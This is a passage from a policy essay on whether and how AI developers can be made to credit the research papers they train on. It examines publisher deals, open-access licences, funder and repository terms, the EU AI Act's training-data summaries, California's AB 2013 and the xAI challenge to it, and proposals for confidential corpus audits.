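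Many authors don't hear about the deals. Taylor & Francis authors complained to The Bookseller that nobody had told them or let them opt out. An editor there told one author that the standard contracts "do not enable authors to opt out from a specific use", in an exchange reprinted in TAA's *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (2024).

Some publishers do ask. De Gruyter Brill sends authors an addendum if their contract doesn't clearly cover AI, and leaves out the books of those who don't sign. Cambridge University Press lets authors choose and offers a 20% royalty, mainly to book authors, according to a white paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026), in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*. They calculate what this would mean for a $5 million deal covering the roughly 141,000 books that Cambridge published between 2014 and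 2024:

5,000,000 × 0.20 / 141,000 ≈ $7 per book

Most academics would surely prefer a citation to seven dollars. If a publisher needs an author's signature, the author could ask for a credit clause in return, and a learned society could do so for all its members. Authors with older contracts may have the most bargaining power. Schneider and colleagues recall that in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001) the US Supreme Court sided with freelance writers whose newspaper articles publishers had put into electronic databases without further permission. Journal authors are in a weaker position if they have signed away all their rights.

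Taxpayers have no contract with Microsoft or Informa, so they can't sue Microsoft over a clause in the companies' agreement, even if a public grant paid for every experiment in an article.

### Selling what is already free

A publisher can insist on credit only if an AI company needs something from the publisher. The company can download a CC BY paper for free and train on it privately without having to credit anyone. The publisher can still sell well-organised files and prompt notice of retractions, but a company that dislikes the attribution clause can do without them.

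Closing one website doesn't help much when copies are available elsewhere. UCL Press, which publishes open access books, has seen AI tools link to its books on its own site, authors' websites and distributors' platforms. Smith's article isn't under CC BY, but her university has put a scan online, which a company willing to rely on fair use could take.

Open access therefore weakens this way of enforcing credit. A publisher has the most bargaining power over paywalled papers and the least over those a funder has required it to make free. Even paywalled papers would lose some of their value if American courts settled that training is fair use, because publishers would then be selling access and convenience, not permission to train. Schneider and colleagues think that the rulings so far may call some of the large deals into question, but that companies could still have reasons to sign them.

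### Grant conditions and the US government's licence

Public funders also contract with the universities and researchers they fund. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, requires a CC BY licence for most research articles as a condition of its grants. It could also forbid grant holders to supply unpublished data to an AI company unless the agreement includes a credit clause. But none of these terms bind a company that crawls the published paper.

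Under US federal grant rules, universities may own the copyright in work they produce with federal money, but the funding agency keeps a "royalty-free, nonexclusive, and irrevocable" right to use it for federal purposes. The agency may also authorise others to do so.

This licence lets the government use papers but places no duty on other readers. An agency could give a company a large collection of funded papers to build, say, a medical model for federal hospitals, and require credit in return. If it didn't require credit, the authors would have little ground for complaint. It is uncertain whether training a commercial chatbot counts as a federal purpose. A company that can crawl the open copies doesn't need the government's licence unless a court decides that its training requires permission.

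Funders have more power when an AI company wants public money or computing time. They could then require the company to publish a list of the research papers in its training corpus. This condition would cover every paper the company trained on, so the company could not avoid it by crawling open copies.

### Repositories and bulk access

A repository can set conditions for anyone who uses its collection. PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, forbids bulk downloading by crawlers except through designated services. Oxford's Bodleian Libraries adopted an AI policy on 29 September 2026 that keeps research as open as possible but allows "technical, contractual or other measures" against the risks of AI crawling. The policy does not list citation among the conditions the libraries might impose, though they could add it (Bodleian Libraries, 2026).

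Such terms bind developers who accept them, for instance by signing up for bulk access. A notice at the bottom of a web page is much weaker, since a crawler's owner can say that nobody agreed to it. Terms face a further difficulty in the United States, where Judge Alsup in 2024 rejected an attempt by X (formerly Twitter) to use its terms of service to stop the data company Bright Data from copying public posts. He objected that X was trying to create a private version of copyright over posts its users owned. Other judges may disagree, but a repository of papers that belong to their authors could face the same objection.

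Technical barriers to crawling would push AI companies towards signing bulk-access agreements, but Caroline Ball told a webinar run by the library association UKSG (2026) that nothing was robust enough to stop harvesting on this scale. She added that attempts to block crawlers would probably make the web worse for ordinary readers. Bulk-access agreements therefore work best for material with no open copy elsewhere, or when clean files save the developer enough work that it would accept a credit clause in return.

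MIT illustrates why universities may hesitate to require credit from AI companies. It requires theses to be public, and some authors have asked its libraries whether companies will train on theirs without consent. Licensing collections to AI companies could pay for hosting them, and contracts could protect sensitive archives. But the libraries have long wanted licences to allow whatever copyright law allows, and a compulsory credit clause would add a restriction that the law doesn't impose.

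MIT's researchers also train models on papers. Schneider and colleagues describe one project that used about 12,000 papers to work out how to make new materials. A strict clause would bind this project too, although its researchers could comply by publishing a list of the papers.

### The Bodleian's agreement with OpenAI

The Bodleian had an unusually good opportunity to demand credit. In March 2025 Oxford announced a five-year collaboration with OpenAI that included digitising 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*, the collections had not been available online before, so OpenAI could not crawl an open copy. Because the copyright had expired, a contract was the only practical way to require credit.

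The announcement described how scholars would be able to search the texts but did not mention training. In September 2026 The Guardian reported on internal documents showing that the scans had gone into OpenAI's training set. Oxford denied hiding this and said that the material was modest in scale and out of copyright, that OpenAI's use was not exclusive, and that the library would publish the scans openly within months (quoted in *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training*, The News International, 2026).

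Oxford's statement doesn't mention credit. The library secured public access, which is its mission, but once the scans are online, other companies can take them without signing anything. The library could have asked OpenAI to publish a list of the dissertations it trained on, and to name the author and the library whenever ChatGPT quoted one. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI gave $50 million to a group of research institutions that included the Bodleian, so it could easily have afforded to comply.

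Oxford still has some bargaining power as a customer. Under the same collaboration, it planned to give 3,000 academics and staff access to ChatGPT Edu. A university that buys a chatbot can require the vendor to name each retrieved paper's authors and to provide complete retrieval logs, with users' identities removed. These requirements would bind OpenAI even for papers it had crawled from the open web. They would cover only answers given to that university's users, so universities would achieve more by negotiating together.

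## Laws that require developers to describe their training data

Unlike a contract, a law can bind every company that offers a model in a given market, including those that took papers from the open web and never dealt with a publisher. The European Union and California now have laws that require companies to describe their training data, but not to credit anyone for it. These descriptions matter because nearly every way of obtaining credit starts with proof that a company used a particular paper.

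Lee, the ecologist who recognised her own phrases in a chatbot's answer, needed that proof before she could rely on CC BY. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper for California's legislators from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee, counts more than 50 lawsuits over AI training and notes that many creators do not know which works the training datasets contain. It describes developers downloading web pages and feeding them, "scrubbed of attribution", to models. Ai2 did not do this to research papers, but outsiders can't tell what other companies did unless those companies publish the details.

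### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This includes free and open-source models. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary on the day of release, and older models have until 2 August 2027. A company that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change the summary.

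How much a company must reveal depends on where it got the text.

| Source of the text | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, a general description of the rest |
| Web pages it crawled | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Works licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of content |
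| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| Text written by AI models | The models' names, with links to their summaries where available |

Smaller companies may list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. A domain here means a whole website, so a university's repository, press office and student newspaper could all share one entry.

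The Commission left out individual works because the law asks only for a summary and because it wanted to protect trade secrets. To protect those secrets, it also lets companies withhold the proportions in which they mixed their sources. Companies need only report the total amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens falls in the same range as a corpus three thousand times smaller.

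The weakest entry in the table is for licensed works. A company that had licensed the archives of five academic publishers could comply by ticking "yes" and "text". The Commission reasons that rights holders need little information about these works because they are parties to the licences, but while Taylor & Francis is a party to its licences, its authors are not.

Under the summary's entry on AI-written text, a company that trained on text from Qwen3 would have to name Qwen3 and link to that model's own summary, if there is one. An author could then trace the training data back one more model, which makes it a little harder for a company to hide its use of papers by training on another model's output. The mandatory part of the summary doesn't cover pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

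### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. It can order corrections, and the maximum fine is

the larger of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. This is by far the largest penalty in any arrangement for crediting research, though it applies to a bad summary, not a missing credit.

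The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not weaken the rules on training-data summaries. According to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, legislators kept the original timetable for these summaries even though the industry had asked for more time.

Fines are unlikely to come quickly. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mostly held technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify, and would use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these powers include compelling any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and information.

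The office may verify that a company has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission has ruled out checking whether a company used any specific work. If a company left out a source, the office would probably need a tip to find out. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and a complaint tool for the public. The whistleblower channel seems more promising because employees, unlike authors, can see the training data.

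Lee could use the law to complain that a company had published no summary, or that it had crawled arXiv, a large free repository of research papers, and not listed it. But she could not use it to complain that the company had trained on her paper without naming her.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, which the governor signed in September 2024, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI that is available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the twelve topics from a court order. The ones that matter most to a researcher are:

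- the sources or owners of the datasets,
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or are entirely in the public domain,
- whether the developer bought or licensed them,
- how the developer cleaned or modified them, and why, and
- when the developer collected the data and first used them.

Nearly every developer will answer yes to the question about copyright, because almost any collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so the answers will rarely be informative. The question about owners could be far more useful than the European tick box if companies had to name the publishers that had licensed archives to them. But the statute doesn't define how specific a high-level summary has to be.

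AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022 and, unlike the European template, makes no allowance for small companies. It has no penalties of its own. *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Jones Walker, 2026), a law firm's commentary, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) both expect the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. Private citizens can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and an author who gave her paper away would struggle to show such a loss.

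### xAI's trade secrets

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". If a state forces a company to publish a trade secret, xAI argued, it destroys the company's property and owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The next day xAI posted a brief disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no secrets.

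On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had argued in general terms. It conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. On appeal, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that the company still had not identified any secret it would have to publish.

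For research papers, the objection is mostly weak. Every AI company knows about arXiv and PubMed Central and knows that research papers are good training data, so a company gives nothing away by admitting it used them. A complete list of papers is more sensitive, because a rival could compare it with everything in the repository and see which papers the company's filters had rejected. A commercial developer may have spent a lot of money on those filters. That is a fair reason not to publish the whole list, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell Lee whether her own paper is on it.

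### Compelled speech and the appeal

xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. American courts are usually hostile to such laws, but they are more lenient about commercial speech, which includes facts that help people decide what to buy. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably belonged in that category. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

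The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical or scientific data before relying on its answers. Still, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He also did not accept, at this stage, that the law was too vague to obey. He noted that xAI claimed the word "dataset" was unclear but had used it without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

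The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. xAI argues in its brief that California has offered no better reason for the law than "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The state calls the required summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Developers have to comply with AB 2013 for now, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it while the case continues, so a decision would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

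Forrest's question is important for authors because California has defended the law as a way to help consumers. Someone choosing between two chatbots may care whether either of them trained on medical research, but probably doesn't need to know whether one trained on Lee's paper. If the state wanted a list of individual works, it would do better to argue that authors need one to enforce their rights. Some supporters of AB 2013 have come close to making that argument. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which two AI policy groups and several prominent researchers warned that undisclosed training data can conceal copyrighted or illegal material.

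### Looking for one arXiv paper

Suppose Lee also posted her 2022 paper on arXiv and wants to know whether ChatGPT's models trained on it. She starts with OpenAI's California disclosure. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems by broad source: public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI began collecting the data around 2018.

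Her paper is public and appeared after 2018, so OpenAI could have used it, but the same is true of almost everything published on the web since then. OpenAI's summary would be the same if the company had never used arXiv, so she can't tell from it whether her paper was included. xAI's disclosure also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material, so she can't tell whether xAI used her paper either.

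Lee would learn more from a summary in the European format. If a company had crawled arXiv itself, the site would almost certainly be among the top 10% of domains that the summary lists, because most websites are tiny and arXiv holds millions of papers. She would then know that the company had trained on something from arXiv, but not which papers.

The company might instead have used a ready-made collection of arXiv papers. It only has to name a public dataset if

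size of the dataset / size of all the public datasets used > 3%,

counting each type of content separately. Three million papers at 9,600 tokens each, the average for the academic PDFs in Olmo 3's corpus, come to about 29 billion tokens. If the company used 5 trillion tokens of public text, arXiv's share would be

29 billion / 5,000 billion ≈ 0.6%.

A company could therefore train on every paper on arXiv without naming the dataset or listing arXiv as a domain. It would only have to describe its smaller datasets in general terms, and "scientific text" might be enough.

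Lee could learn more if the company had used a much larger public collection. Ai2's 805 billion tokens of academic PDFs would make up 16% of those 5 trillion tokens, so the company would have to name the collection and link to it. She could then download it and search for her paper. But she could not be sure that the company's filters had kept the paper, because a company that uses part of a dataset only has to describe in general terms how it chose that part.

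She could also write to the company. The European Commission recommends that companies answer rights holders who ask whether they trained on content from a particular domain. Answering is voluntary, and the recommendation only covers domains missing from the published list. If arXiv is on the list, the recommendation doesn't cover Lee's question. If it isn't, a company that answers would still only tell her whether it trained on content from arXiv, not which papers it used.

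None of this is necessary for Olmo 3, because Ai2 published the corpus and Lee can search it for a sentence from her paper. The template has an optional field where other companies could list individual works, but they have little reason to use it, since a list would mainly help people who want to sue them or ask them for money.

### A bill that would cover individual works

Another Californian bill, AB 412, would go much further than AB 2013 by requiring developers to identify each work they trained on that is registered with the US Copyright Office. Copyright owners could ask a developer whether it had used their works, and sue if it failed to answer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who proposed the bill, and the artists' groups supporting her argued that copyright is of little use to people who can't find out who copied them, and the search for Lee's paper suggests they are right.

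The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the information developers would need often does not exist, and that only the largest companies could afford to try to assemble it. Much web text has no named author, title or date, and none of it comes with a registration number. People can search the Copyright Office's online catalogue by title, name, keyword or number, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee, but a developer with an anonymous paragraph has none of these, so the catalogue is not much help.

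The Assembly passed the bill in 2025, and the Senate held it over into 2026, the last year of the legislative session. Bills that had not passed when the session ended in November have to start again.

AB 412 would do little for most researchers because few of them register the copyright in their papers. It would not cover Lee's paper.

### What DOIs and arXiv numbers make possible

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection is much less convincing for research papers than for anonymous web text. Most recent journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that identifies the article wherever it is copied. Every paper on arXiv has a number, which appears in its web address and usually in the margin of its first page. A company that downloaded Lee's paper from arXiv and recorded the address already has what it needs to identify the paper.

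These codes can also be used to look up credit and funding information. Crossref, the non-profit organisation that registers most scholarly DOIs, keeps public records of titles and authors. It also records the licence and funder when publishers supply them. A company could use these records to identify which of its papers carried CC BY and which a public agency had funded. Olmo 3's academic collection contains 83.8 million documents. At 30 characters per code, a list of identifiers for that many documents would take up only about 2.5 gigabytes.

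The matching would be imperfect. Smith's 1975 paper is older than the DOI system, so even if her publisher has since given it a DOI, the scan won't show it. A company would have to match the paper by title and author. Software that looked for DOIs anywhere in a document would also make mistakes, because a reference list may contain dozens of DOIs for other papers. It should take the DOI from the web address or the first page. Lee's paper has at least two identifiers, one for the arXiv version and one for the journal version, and someone has to link them. Identifiers won't help if the company trained on lecture notes that retold her argument.

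These problems would leave gaps in a list but don't justify having none, especially since a law could require companies to report the papers they can identify and estimate how many they missed.

If a paper has no code, its author can give the company a few distinctive sentences to search for, so the company doesn't need to know beforehand who wrote each document. The information is missing only if the company has deleted the text, and a law could require the company to keep it for as long as the model is on sale.

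The cost to small developers is a more serious worry. Indexing trillions of tokens is cheap for OpenAI but might not be for a start-up with ten employees. But small developers often train on public datasets, and whoever compiles a dataset could publish one list of identifiers for everyone who uses it. Developers would then only have to report what they had added or removed.

### Confidential access for auditors

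If companies won't publish their lists, an auditor could search the corpus for authors and keep the rest secret. It might work like this:

1. Lee sends the auditor her paper and its identifiers.
2. The auditor searches the company's corpus for the identifiers, the title and several unusual sentences.
3. The auditor checks any match by hand, so that a document that merely cites or quotes Lee doesn't count as her paper.
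4. Lee learns whether the final corpus contained her paper, in how many copies, and whether her name and licence notice were still attached.
5. The company's filters, proportions and other sources stay confidential.

The newspapers suing OpenAI had to file their lawsuit before their lawyers could search its training data on supervised machines. An auditor could take requests from thousands of authors and search for all their work at once.

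Funders could use the same service. If a research council submitted 2,000 papers chosen at random from all those it had funded, and the auditor found 700 of them, the council would know that the company had trained on roughly 33% to 37% of the research it had funded. No summary published so far is nearly that precise. The council could use the figure in negotiations, for example when the company applied for public computing time.

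The auditor would have to make sure that the company had handed over the whole corpus. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta told plaintiffs in a copyright suit that it had trained on just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me".

An auditor could compare the corpus with the company's download records and training logs. The auditor could also test whether the model reproduces long passages from papers that are supposedly not in the corpus.

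The EU could set up such audits more easily than California, because the AI Office can already compel companies to hand over information. But the European Commission has said that the office won't look for specific works, so the office would have to change its approach or let independent auditors search. It would also have to decide who pays. A small fee per search would be reasonable for a publisher with thousands of articles, but a researcher with one paper might not pay it just to confirm that a company had copied her work.
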